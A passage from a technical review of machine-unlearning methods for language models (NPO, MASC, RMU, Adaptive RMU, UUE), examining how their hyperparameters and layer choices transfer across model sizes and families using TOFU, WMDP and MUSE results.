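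There is little evidence on how NPO itself transfers across model sizes. *Negative Preference Optimization* ran its TOFU experiments only on Llama-2-7B-chat. Wang and colleagues used two sizes and kept β = 0.5 and five epochs for both, but halved the learning rate for the larger model. Their main score was extraction strength, which is based on how much of an answer a user must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. Higher values mean stronger memorisation. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) found extraction strength to be the most reliable of the measures it tested under attempts to recover knowledge. The results for the 5% forget set are below.

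| Before → after NPO | Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength, forget set | 0.56 → 0.13 | 0.77 → 0.08 |
| Extraction strength, retain set | 0.44 → 0.09 | 0.83 → 0.17 |
| Model utility | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.63 → 0.53 |

The larger model started with more memorised text than the smaller one and ended with slightly less. With the 1% and 10% forget sets, however, it ended with slightly more (0.12 against 0.09 and 0.14 against 0.10). The predicted under-forgetting is therefore small at most, and the models also differed in family and learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Both models lost about four fifths of their extraction strength on the retain set, so the shared β was not a good setting for either. Model utility, which includes general knowledge, shows less damage and favours the larger model.

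### MASC and its stopping rule

NPO and SimNPO still need a training length. MASC (margin self-correction), the method that Di Gennaro and colleagues propose, stops according to a measurement made during training. It works on one token at a time. At each position in a forget-set answer, the model reads the true text so far, and MASC compares the logit z of the true next token with those of the k most likely alternatives, S:

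$$m = \beta z_{\text{true}} - \log\sum_{v \in S} e^{\beta z_v}$$

The margin m is large when the model strongly prefers the true token. With β = 1, the sigmoid of m is the true token's probability when the choice is only between it and the k alternatives. MASC counts a token as suppressed if this restricted probability is at most a threshold ρ, or equivalently if m ≤ τ, where τ = log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

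For example, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.7, τ is 0.85. If the true token has a logit of 10 and three alternatives have logits of 8, 7 and 7, then m = 10 − 8.55 = 1.45 and the restricted probability is 0.81, so the token is not yet suppressed. Lowering its logit to 9 gives m = 0.45 and a probability of 0.61, which is low enough to count as suppressed.

The forget loss for a token is

$$\frac{\max\left(0,\; m - (\tau - \eta)\right)}{\eta}$$

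with a small buffer η, which is 0.25 on TOFU. In the example, the loss is 3.4 at the first margin and 0 at the second. While the loss is positive, training lowers the true token's logit and raises those of the alternatives. Once the margin is below τ − η, the token contributes no forget gradient at all, whereas NPO's factor only fades. MASC adds a penalty for diverging from the original model on the retain set.

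The stopping rule uses 8 to 16 forget-set examples drawn at random from outside the current batch. At regular checks, MASC computes the share of tokens in each answer that still have m > τ and averages these shares. Training stops at the first check where the average is at or below a tolerance α. On TOFU, α is 0.475, so training can stop while nearly half of the tokens are still above τ.

Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that if β = 1 and at least a fraction 1 − α of an answer's T tokens are suppressed, the probability of producing the whole answer is at most ρ^⌈(1 − α)T⌉. For a 40-token answer with the TOFU settings, this bound is 0.7²¹, or about 0.0006.

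The guarantee may not hold for a particular answer, because the rule checks an average over a few examples. The bound also applies only to random sampling. A token with a restricted probability of 0.61 counts as suppressed but is still the model's first choice, so a user who always takes the most likely token could in principle still recover the text. The bound does not cover rewordings of the same fact either.

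The rule was fast and fairly stable. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, MASC stopped after 80 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5 over five runs. It took 88 seconds, compared with 542 for SimNPO. A higher learning rate led to an earlier stop, so the rule adjusts training length to the learning rate and might also adjust it to model size.

It still needs tuning, however. The tolerance α was 0.475 on TOFU, 0.55 on MUSE news and 0.10 on MUSE books, and ρ, k, β and the loss weight also varied between benchmarks. Raising the number of alternatives, k, from 10 to 1,000 on TOFU made the threshold condition easier to meet, and ROUGE on the forget set rose from 0.30 to 0.64. The rule also cannot simply be applied to SimNPO or gradient difference, because the share of unsuppressed tokens stayed close to its initial value when Di Gennaro and colleagues tracked it under those methods.

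### The Qwen2.5 scaling study

Di Gennaro and colleagues used TOFU to test SimNPO and MASC on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The exponents given earlier, 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for reworded ones, describe these models before unlearning. The table gives values from the power laws fitted after unlearning, with ROUGE measured on the forget set.

| From 0.5B to 7B, after unlearning | SimNPO | MASC |
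|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, original questions | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.41 |
| ROUGE, reworded questions | 0.33 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.29 |
| Model utility | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0.40 → 0.60 |

The power law fits utility closely (R² of 0.99 for SimNPO and 0.96 for MASC). The forget scores fluctuate with no clear trend, and the power law fits them poorly (R² between 0.34 and 0.45).

The models had different scores on the original questions before training on the invented facts, so similar scores after unlearning don't show that both methods forget equally well at every size. The untouched models scored 0.20 at 0.5B, 0.19 at 1.5B, 0.38 at 3B and 0.43 at 7B. A score of about 0.4 after unlearning is close to the untouched level at 7B but twice that level at 0.5B. The smallest model may have forgotten too little, or it may have kept only the style of the answers, which it also learned from the retain set. A retrained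 model at each size would settle this, but the study reports none for Qwen.

The untouched models' scores also make the exponents from before unlearning harder to interpret. The same kind of fit to those scores gives exponents of about 0.33 for the original questions and 0.32 for reworded ones, so much of the growth with size may come from larger models guessing better rather than memorising more strongly. The difference between 0.269 and 0.111 is more informative, because the untouched models scored about the same on both kinds of question. It suggests that larger models gain more in reproducing an answer to the original question than in giving it when the question is reworded.

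The rise in utility has a similar problem. TOFU's utility score includes questions about real authors and world facts, which larger models tend to answer better anyway. The study's fit uses only utility measured after unlearning, so it does not show whether larger models lost less utility or started with more.

It is also unclear whether all four Qwen models used the same MASC settings, because the appendix lists one group of settings for each benchmark and none for individual models. If the settings were the same, the study would be good evidence that settings transfer over a fourteenfold range of sizes, but otherwise it would show only that the methods transfer. MASC's training length can vary between sizes in either case, because it depends on the stopping rule.

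Results for SimNPO can differ widely even at the same model size. On the 10% TOFU forget set with Llama-2-7B, Fan and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.45. Di Gennaro and colleagues followed recommended settings where they could but got about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. This gap between two implementations makes small differences between model sizes hard to interpret.

The study covers one model family, and its largest model is a tenth the size of a 70B model. A short fine-tuning run implanted the facts, so they may be easier to remove than knowledge that appeared many times in the original training data.

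Finally, the study has no relearning test. Fan and colleagues ran one on only one model size, Llama-2-7B, using 20% of the forget set for up to three epochs, and SimNPO kept a higher forget quality than NPO. Text can also be easy to recover from a model with a low forget score. When Di Gennaro and colleagues rounded the weights of a 7B model to 4 bits after SimNPO had removed the Harry Potter books, its verbatim score rose from 0 to 71.3, while MASC's score stayed at 0.9. They did not repeat this test on the four Qwen sizes, so the amount of recoverable text could differ between those sizes even though the forget scores are flat.

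## Representation misdirection: the steering coefficient and the retain weight

NPO's main setting, β, acts on log-probabilities, which mean the same thing in every model. Representation misdirection (RMU) acts on hidden states, whose norms differ between models and between layers. RMU's steering coefficient c is a length measured on the same scale as these norms, so a value that is large for one model may be small for another. The retain weight α has a similar problem because it multiplies a squared distance between hidden states.

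### How RMU works

RMU grew out of an earlier method. In the first release of their paper, Li and colleagues steered hidden states on hazardous text towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge. They then found that the effect came from the larger norm of the hidden states and not from the direction, so they switched to a random direction. The steps are:

1. Draw a vector with as many entries as the hidden state, each a random number between 0 and 1, and divide the vector by its length. The result is a unit vector u, which stays fixed throughout training.
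2. Choose a layer and keep a frozen copy of the original model.
3. Run forget-set text through the model under training. For each token, compute the squared distance between its hidden state at the chosen layer and the target c·u.
4. Run retain-set text through both models and compute the squared distance between their hidden states at the same layer.
5. Update the model to lower the first distance plus α times the second.

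In symbols,

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h - h^{0}\rVert^2, \qquad L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

where h is a token's hidden state in the model under training, h⁰ is the same token's hidden state in the frozen copy, and 𝔼 is an average over tokens and texts.

The direction u has no negative entries, so it is less random than it sounds. Two vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, compared with near 0 for unrelated directions. This holds at any width, so it should not cause trouble when applying the method to a larger model.

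Li and colleagues update only the feedforward blocks of the chosen layer and the two layers below it. This saves memory, which matters more as models grow. To remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, they alternate between updates on the two subjects. They use Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set because RMU worked better when the retain texts were clearly different from the forget texts.

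If training succeeds, every forget-set token has nearly the same hidden state, c·u, so the later layers receive almost no information about the text. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) tested the consequences on Zephyr-7B. After RMU, the model's highest logit at each step of its answers to WMDP questions was lower and varied less than before. This lower confidence fits the wrong or meaningless answers RMU models give on the forget topics.

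### Settings and results for three models

Li and colleagues chose settings separately for each of three models.

| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering coefficient c | 6.5 | 300 | 300 |
| Retain weight α | 1,200 | 350 | 1,600 |
| α/c | 185 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| WMDP biology, before → after | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| WMDP cyber, before → after | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
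| MMLU, before → after | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The results are similar across the three models, but the settings differ widely. The steering coefficient c is 46 times as large for Yi and Mixtral as for Zephyr, and the ratio of the retain weight α to c differs by a factor of about 158 between Zephyr and Yi.

Yi and Mixtral have the same c, so comparing them gives some idea of what α does. Mixtral's α is more than four times as large, and Mixtral kept slightly more of the hazardous knowledge and more of the harmless knowledge closest to it. On MMLU virology, Yi fell from 57.2% to 22.3% and Mixtral from 50.0% to 34.3%. On computer security, Yi fell from 84.0% to 46.0% and Mixtral from 80.0% to 58.0%. A larger α should have this effect, although the two models also differ in other ways, including the layer that Li and colleagues chose.

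Parameter count does not explain the jump in c very well. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which has several parallel feedforward blocks in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. Most of the extra parameters in such a model come from these blocks, not from more layers or wider hidden states. Because RMU's losses depend on the hidden states, Mixtral may be closer to a 7B model for RMU than its total size suggests, yet its c is the same as Yi's.

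Width does not explain the jump either. If the typical size of each entry in a hidden state stays the same, the norm grows with the square root of the width. Llama 3 70B is twice as wide as Llama 3 8B, so its norm would be about 1.4 times as large. A 46-fold increase would need hidden states more than 2,000 times as wide.

It is also unclear how precise these values are, because Li and colleagues list the layers and training lengths they searched but not the values of c and α they tried. A much smaller c might have worked on Mixtral too.

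The training length needed probably depends on c as well. In Yi-34B, the norm of the forget-set hidden states rose sharply only after about 200 steps. Li and colleagues searched over 150, 300 and 500 steps, so the 150-step runs would have ended before this rise. With an Adam-type optimiser, a more distant target also takes more steps to reach. Someone who raises c for a larger model but keeps the old training length could therefore get too little forgetting and wrongly attribute it to c.

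### Why c and α depend on each other

The gradient of the forget loss with respect to a forget-set hidden state is 2(h − cu). The gradient of the weighted retain loss with respect to a retain-set hidden state is 2α(h − h⁰). The retain gradient is zero at the first step because the model is identical to its frozen copy, so the retain weight α has no effect until the retain-set hidden states start to change.

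When c is much larger than the norm of h, the forget gradient starts at about 2c. The retain gradient reaches the same size once a retain-set hidden state drifts by c/α, which is 0.005 with Zephyr's settings, 0.19 with Mixtral's and 0.86 with Yi's. A drift of 0.86 is large for a hidden state of norm 2 but very small for one of norm 100. So even the ratio α/c is a poor measure of how strongly a model is protected unless the norm of its hidden states is also known.

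The two gradients also interact through the model's parameters, since one update changes the hidden states of both kinds of text. A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that shifting the forget-set hidden states by a vector d also shifts the retain-set hidden states by κd, where κ is a small number. The total loss is then

$$\lVert h^{0} + d - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\kappa^2\lVert d\rVert^2$$

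and it is lowest at

$$d = \frac{c\,u - h^{0}}{1 + \alpha\kappa^2}$$

The forget-set hidden states therefore move a fraction 1/(1 + ακ²) of the way to the target. With α = 1,200, this fraction is 68% if κ is 0.02 but only 8% if κ is 0.1. The steering coefficient c changes the distance to the target but not this fraction, so doubling a large c roughly doubles the shift in both the forget-set and retain-set hidden states.

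Real training is more complicated, because the model can lower κ by learning to tell the two kinds of text apart, and training may stop well before the loss reaches its minimum. But the calculation suggests why α could need retuning at another model size. If larger models separate the forget and retain texts better, κ is smaller and they need a smaller α. That would fit Yi's α of 350, but not Mixtral's 1,600.

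It also suggests that α should not need retuning if the user scales c in proportion to the length of the hidden states and κ has not changed. If the hidden states in a new model are ten times as long and c is also ten times as large, both losses grow by a factor of 100 for the same relative changes, so their balance stays the same.

### When c is smaller than the hidden state

Dang and colleagues found that RMU can fail when c is too small for the layer. They kept the values published for Zephyr, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and applied RMU at every layer from 3 to 31. It worked well at layers 3 to 10 and poorly at layers 11 to 31.

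The norms of the forget-set hidden states changed at about the same point. In the early layers, the norms started below 6.5 and rose towards it during training, and the forget loss converged. In the middle and later layers, the norms started above 6.5 and stayed there, and the loss did not converge. Dang and colleagues concluded that RMU works when c is greater than the norm of the forget-set hidden states.

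The loss formula does not predict this failure, because ‖h − cu‖² is smallest at h = cu whether the hidden state starts out longer or shorter than c. A plausible explanation is that RMU trains only three layers, each of which adds its output to a running total from the layers below. These layers can reach a distant target by adding the same large vector to every forget-set token, but to reach a target shorter than the running total, they would have to cancel what the earlier layers had added, which differs from token to token. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

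The evidence for the condition is also narrow, because it comes from one model with one value of c. Dang and colleagues kept α at 1,200 at every layer, so some of the failures in later layers may come from a retain weight that was too strong there. However, when they added noise to the hidden states of Zephyr, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the deeper layers reacted less. This supports the condition, because it suggests that disrupting deeper layers takes a larger c.

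The coefficient c can also be too large. At layer 7 of Zephyr, larger values lowered WMDP accuracy further but also significantly reduced MMLU accuracy. By c = 5, most forget-set hidden states already pointed almost exactly along u, so increasing c further barely changed their direction and mainly made the vectors longer.

Given these limits, copying c to another model could make the target too short or too long. If the hidden states at the chosen layer of a larger model have a norm of 20, a target with norm 6.5 would probably cause under-forgetting. Copying Yi's c of 300 to layer 7 of Zephyr would make the target at least 46 times as long as the typical hidden state there, which risks collapse.

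### Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues' variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed c with a multiple of the hidden state's own norm:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\bigl\lVert h - \beta\,\lVert h^{0}\rVert\,u\bigr\rVert^2$$

The factor β is unrelated to the β in NPO. With β = 5, a hidden state of norm 4 gets a target of norm 20, and one of norm 40 gets a target of norm 200. The norm comes from the frozen model, so the program can compute it once and store it, and training takes no more compute than with ordinary RMU.

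Dang and colleagues tried β values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for 5. They kept α at 1,200, the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the training length at 500 steps. The table gives accuracy before and after unlearning at layer 7.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 64.8% → 26.1% | 41.1% → 25.5% | 60.0% → 56.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 23.7% | 43.5% → 26.5% | 58.1% → 55.0% |
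| Mistral-7B | 67.3% → 26.3% | 44.1% → 26.3% | 58.7% → 55.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2% → 29.3% | 43.9% → 26.8% | 62.0% → 60.0% |

The same settings brought all four models close to chance on WMDP and lowered their MMLU scores by 2 to 3.5 points. This is fairly good evidence that β and α can carry over between model families, and it fits the calculation above, in which α can stay the same when the target grows with the hidden states. However, Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so the table covers only three families. The models are also all about the same size, because Dang and colleagues lacked the computing power for larger ones.

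Some of the improvement over ordinary RMU may come from stronger unlearning. At layer 7 of Zephyr, ordinary RMU left biology at 28.8%, cyber at 28.8% and MMLU at 56.8% in the same study. Adaptive RMU unlearned more but lowered MMLU by another 1.8 points. Li and colleagues' run used the same model, layer, c and α as the ordinary RMU run but left biology at 31.2%, so differences of two or three points can arise without any change to these settings.

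The gain from Adaptive RMU over ordinary RMU is clearer in the layers where c = 6.5 was too small. Averaged over layers 11 to 31 of Zephyr, accuracy was 15.6 points lower on biology and 9.6 points lower on cyber with Adaptive RMU.

A target longer than the hidden state does not guarantee forgetting. In Yi-6B, Adaptive RMU reduced the biology score to about 26% when applied at layer 7 or 9, but at layer 8 the score was almost unchanged at 63.3%. In Llama-3-8B, it had little effect on biology at layers 10 to 13. The target was five times as long as the hidden state in all of these runs, so something other than its length must have caused the failures.

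Whether the settings work also depends on the choice of texts, even for the same model. Dang and colleagues used the same β and α to remove economics, law and physics knowledge from Zephyr instead of hazardous knowledge. At layer 7, accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects fell from 58.9% to 39.4%, whereas unlearning WMDP at the same layer had lowered MMLU accuracy by only about 3 points.

Changing the retain set caused the opposite failure. When Dang and colleagues replaced Wikitext with biology papers and code-related texts from outside the forget set, unlearning at layer 7 left Zephyr with a biology score of 62.6%, compared with 23.7% with Wikitext. The new retain texts share much more vocabulary with the forget set. By Dang and colleagues' measure, about 21% of the individual words in the biology retain texts also occurred in the forget texts, and about 28% for cyber. In the simplified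 calculation, more overlap means a larger κ, which makes the same α much more restrictive. At layer 6, the same change led to collapse instead, with MMLU at 30.1%.

Adaptive RMU therefore removes one source of difference between models, the scale of the hidden states. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to search for β, but argue that this takes much less work because they no longer have to look for a new c at each layer. The retain weight, layer, learning rate and training length also need tuning, and all of them could depend on model size.

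Choosing a very large c or β just to stay above the norm is not safe either. In the follow-up paper *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. The correct answer stayed the same, so a model with intact general knowledge should have lost little accuracy. On Zephyr, RMU with c = 6.5 lost 19% of the original model's accuracy on these altered questions, and Adaptive RMU with β = 3 lost 30%. The loss tended to grow as c or β increased.

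Ordinary MMLU questions rarely contain forget-set terms, so scores on them don't reflect most of this damage. Tuning c only on WMDP and ordinary MMLU is therefore likely to give too large a value. The methods derived from preference training, including NPO, did even worse on the altered questions, losing 43% on average.

### Settings chosen at nearly the same size

The large differences between Zephyr, Yi and Mixtral could come from size, model family, layer choice or chance in the search. Comparing models of 6 to 8 billion parameters removes most of the difference in size.

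In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tuned RMU on the instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B. They used the WMDP biology texts as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set, and trained layers 5 to 7, as Li and colleagues did in Zephyr. They chose a steering coefficient of c = 20 and a retain weight of α = 90. Biology accuracy fell from 70% to 26%, and MMLU fell from 64% to 59%.

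Researchers working on private data tuned a modified RMU on Llama-3-8B and on GPT-J-6B, an older open model. They wanted to suppress single tokens in invented Social Security numbers, which they had taught the models through fine-tuning, and in email addresses the models had memorised during pretraining. The training again covered layers 5 to 7.

| Model | Knowledge to remove | c | α | α/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
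| Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology and cyber | 6.5 | 1,200 | 185 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous biology | 20 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Social Security numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Email addresses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| GPT-J-6B | Social Security numbers | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | Email addresses | 0.16 | 329 | about 2,000 |

The settings vary more in this table than between Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. In GPT-J, changing only the kind of private data changed c by a factor of about 6,000. The original model's hidden states have much the same norm in both cases, so their scale cannot explain such a large difference.

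However, the private-data values are weak evidence about good settings because RMU worked badly on these tasks. On GPT-J, its forgetting scores were about 20 out of 100 for the Social Security numbers and 16 for the email addresses, while the best method scored above 97 on both. When no setting works well, small random differences can determine which one scores best. The learning rates, between 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 8 × 10⁻⁴, were also at least ten times the rate that Che and colleagues used, which could shift the best c and α.

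Zephyr and Llama-3-8B on WMDP are a better comparison, because unlearning succeeded on both and the layers and much of the data were the same. Between them, c differs by a factor of 3, α by a factor of 13 and α/c by a factor of about 41. Since these models are close in size (7B and 8B), the 158-fold difference in α/c between Zephyr and Yi-34B is poor evidence that model size affects this ratio.

The two groups' different goals probably explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues needed only the final model. Che and colleagues needed models at several stages of unlearning, so they looked for settings that removed the knowledge gradually over eight checkpoints as well as settings that gave a good final result.

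A wide range of values for the retain weight α may also work well. Adaptive RMU with α = 1,200 lowered Llama-3-8B's biology score to 29.3% and its MMLU score by 2 points, while Che and colleagues' α of 90 lowered them to 26% and by 5 points. The two runs had different targets, and only one also removed cyber knowledge, but both worked with retain weights that differed by a factor of 13. Two groups can therefore publish very different retain weights even when either value would have worked on both models.

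## Representation misdirection: which layers to change

RMU needs a layer number as well as c and α. The same layer number corresponds to a different relative depth in a deeper model. The choice of layer also affects which value of c is suitable, because hidden states tend to have larger norms in deeper layers.

### Why RMU changes only three layers

RMU computes both of its losses from the hidden states at one layer, ℓ. The layers above ℓ don't affect those hidden states, so they receive no gradient and keep their original weights. Every layer up to ℓ could change, but Li and colleagues found that updating ℓ and the two layers before it was enough. This saves memory because training needs gradients and optimiser values for only three layers.

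Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the method works partly because the unchanged layers above ℓ cannot properly process the lengthened hidden states. Applying the loss near the top of the model would leave few later layers to disrupt.

RMU changes three layers regardless of model size, so it changes a smaller share of deeper models. The last column of the table lists the layers at the relative depths that Li and colleagues chose, 22% to 25%.

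| Layers in the model | Example | Share of layers changed | Relative depth of layer 7 | Layers at 22–25% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Llama 3.2 1B | 19% | 44% | 4 |
| 32 | Zephyr-7B, Mixtral-8x7B | 9% | 22% | 7–8 |
| 60 | Yi-34B | 5% | 12% | 13–15 |
| 80 | Llama 3 70B | 4% | 9% | 18–20 |

Yi-34B's biology score still fell to about the same level as Zephyr's, even though unlearning changed a smaller share of its layers. Changing three layers therefore seems to be enough in a 60-layer model, though this doesn't show that it is enough in an 80-layer one.

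Li and colleagues concede that changing only three layers perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they trained an unlearned Mistral-7B further on the cyber forget set, its cyber score recovered, which supports that worry. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the hidden states, at every layer of the unlearned models. The probes did only slightly better than chance. However, the layers below the three changed ones still have their original weights, so only the scores from the changed layers upwards can reflect unlearning.

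### The WMDP search and relative depth

Li and colleagues searched from the third layer to the last, with three training lengths. Trying every combination takes about 90 runs on a 32-layer model and about 230 on an 80-layer one, before any tuning of c or α. Each run also needs more compute on the larger model, so a rule for choosing the layer would save a lot.

Li and colleagues chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which both have 32 layers, and layer 15 for Yi-34B, which has 60. The relative depths are 22% for the first two and 25% for Yi. Copying the layer number from Zephyr to Yi would give a layer eight away from their choice, while copying the relative depth would give layer 13, two away. If their numbering starts at 0, layer 7 is the eighth layer and layer 15 the sixteenth, and the relative depths are slightly closer, at 25% and 27%.

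Relative depth therefore fits better than a fixed layer number. The number of layers may also matter more than the number of parameters, because Mixtral has several times as many parameters as Zephyr but the same number of layers and the same chosen layer.

But this rule comes from one deeper model, which also belongs to a different family. Li and colleagues published no scores for individual layers, so layer 7 might have worked almost as well on Yi-34B. Dorna and colleagues' tuning at 1B doesn't test the rule either, because the layers they tried (6, 11 and 16) lie at 38%, 69% and 100% of that model's depth.

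### Layer sweeps in three model families

Dang and colleagues ran Adaptive RMU at every layer from 3 to 31 of Yi-6B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and reported scores for each layer. Adaptive RMU scales its target with the hidden state, so these sweeps measure the effect of layer choice better than runs with a fixed c.

The table lists the layers at which biology accuracy was at most 35%, cyber accuracy was at most 30%, and MMLU fell by no more than 5 points.

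| Model | Layers that met all three conditions |
|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 7, 9, 13, 14, 19, 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5, 6, 7, 8, 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 5, 6, 7, 12, 16, 17 |

Only layer 7 worked in all three models. These cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, and raising the biology limit to 36% and the MMLU limit to 6 points would add layer 9. Still, the sweeps support Li and colleagues' choice for models of this depth. They can't show whether a larger model should use the same layer number or the same relative depth, because all three models have 32 layers.

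Neighbouring layers can also give very different results in Dang and colleagues' tests. In Mistral-7B, unlearning at layer 11 reduced MMLU to 35.1%, while at layer 12 it was 54.5%, with similar biology scores. Li and colleagues chose layer 15 of 60 for Yi-34B. The same relative depth in Yi-6B is layer 8 of 32, where unlearning failed, although it worked at layers 7 and 9. Dang and colleagues give one score per layer, so some of these differences may be chance. Relative depth still seems better for choosing a group of layers to try than for choosing a single layer.

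Unlearning with Adaptive RMU at layer 31, the last layer, left all three biology scores within about a point of their original values and barely changed MMLU. This under-forgetting is expected, because there are no later layers to disrupt.

### Why other studies chose different layers

In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) chose a much earlier layer, layer 3 of Llama-3-8B, at a relative depth of 9%. They needed RMU settings for this model to study how unlearning combines with model compression and with edits to single facts. They tried five retain weights from 1 to 10,000 and five training lengths from 100 to 300 batches. They list the layers searched as "[3, 17]", which probably means only those two, since they list every value for the other settings. Most combinations either had no effect or seriously harmed the model. The best combination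 used layer 3 with a retain weight of 1,000 and 250 batches.

This is poor evidence that layer 3 is the best layer in Llama-3-8B. Che and colleagues later succeeded on the instruction-trained version of this model by training layers 5 to 7, and Dang and colleagues' sweep reverses the order of the two layers:

| Llama-3-8B, Adaptive RMU | Biology | Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.2% | 43.9% | 62.0% |
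| Layer 3 | 46.4% | 32.5% | 60.7% |
| Layer 17 | 35.5% | 28.0% | 61.3% |

The steering coefficient, c, may explain the reversal. Kolbeinsson and colleagues kept the default from Li and colleagues' code rather than searching over c. A fixed c that makes the target long enough at layer 3 may leave it too short at layer 17, whereas Adaptive RMU lengthens the target at deeper layers. The training lengths also differed, at 250 and 500 steps, so c may not be the whole explanation.

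They found no effective RMU settings for Yi 1.5 9B, although RMU had worked on Yi-34B and Adaptive RMU on Yi-6B. A model can therefore need a new search for settings even when its family and size are familiar. Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared 1B and 8B Llama models only on fact editing and compression, so their comparison is not evidence about unlearning.

Wang and colleagues recommend middle layers instead. In their 2025 study they compared RMU at layers 11, 22 and 33 of Llama-2-7B, using the 5% forget set of TOFU. They used a measure called the gradient effect:

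$$e = \nabla_\theta R(D)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Here R(D) is the ordinary next-token loss on a set of texts D. A small training step on the forget loss changes R by roughly −e times the learning rate. A negative e on the forget set therefore means the model gets worse at predicting those texts, which is the aim. On the retain set, e should be zero or positive.

Layer 22 gave the best results, layer 11 was acceptable, and layer 33 made unlearning unstable. The results also varied with c (tested at 0, 1 and 5), especially at layers 11 and 33. At all three layers, the harm to the retain set was about as large as the effect on the forget set.

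Much of the disagreement with Li and colleagues is about what counts as an early layer. Wang and colleagues number the layers up to 33, so their "shallow" layer 11 is a third of the way up and their "middle" layer 22 is two thirds of the way up. They did not test the region Li and colleagues chose, around 22% to 25% of the way up. Wang and colleagues also take gradients of the forget loss alone, without RMU's retain loss, and over all of the model's parameters, while Li and colleagues change only three layers. A layer that is unstable under those conditions might merely be ineffective when only three layers can change, as layer 31 was in Dang and colleagues' sweeps.

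For their main TOFU experiments, Wang and colleagues tuned RMU and used layer 9 of 24 with c = 4 for Phi-1.5, and layer 21 of 32 with c = 2 for Llama-2-7B. The relative depths are 38% and 66%, so neither the layer number nor the relative depth carried over. But these settings are a weak guide to which layers are best, because they did a lot of damage on the retain set. Extraction strength fell to 0 on the 5% forget set in both models, but on the retain set it fell from 0.44 to 0.22 in Phi-1.5 and from 0.83 to 0.13 in Llama-2-7B.

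### Model family, kind of knowledge and choice of score

Results also depend on model family. Dang and colleagues used the same data, target factor and retain weight on three models of similar size, and the results at layers 10 to 13 were very different. Llama-3-8B kept most of its biology knowledge, scoring between 62.8% and 65.2%. Yi-6B's score fell to about 27% at all four layers. Mistral-7B's fell to between 26% and 38%, but its MMLU performance was severely damaged at layers 10 and 11. The difference between two families of 32-layer models can therefore be larger than the two-layer gap between the layer Li and colleagues chose for Yi-34B and the layer that relative depth would give.

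The kind of knowledge being removed also matters. When Dang and colleagues removed economics, law and physics from Zephyr, no layer gave a good result. Among the layers that brought accuracy on all three subjects below 35%, layer 6 did the least damage, but accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects still fell from 58.9% to 45.2%. The effect of a given layer also varied by subject. At layer 19, physics fell from 38.5% to 26.9%, close to chance, but economics fell only from 58.0% to 54.4% and law from 55.6% to 54.4%. A layer tuned on hazardous biology may therefore be wrong for another subject, even in the same model.

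Different scores can favour different layers. In Mistral-7B, layer 8 gave the lowest biology score, 24.5%, but reduced MMLU by 11 points. Layer 3 lowered biology to 28.0% but left cyber almost unchanged at 42.1%. TOFU and WMDP also score different things, but none of these studies compares the same layers of the same model on both benchmarks, so they cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the knowledge being removed.

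### UUE: editing a block of middle layers

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method called untargeted unlearning via null-space-guided editing (UUE). It edits several layers in the middle of the network, which avoids having to choose a single one. UUE leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts a small component, called an adapter, after the feedforward network in each selected layer. The adapter multiplies that network's output by a matrix U, which starts as the identity matrix and so has no effect at first.

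UUE first finds directions in which the outputs for retain-set texts are almost zero. A change limited to these directions barely affects the retain set. It then computes the change E to the adapter by minimising

$$\lVert (U+E)H_F + A_F\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert E\rVert^2$$

where H_F contains the outputs for forget-set tokens and A_F contains versions of them altered to make the original answers more likely. The first term pushes the adapter's output towards −A_F, the opposite of what would strengthen the answers. The second term keeps the change small. The equation has an exact solution, so this step needs no learning rate or training length.

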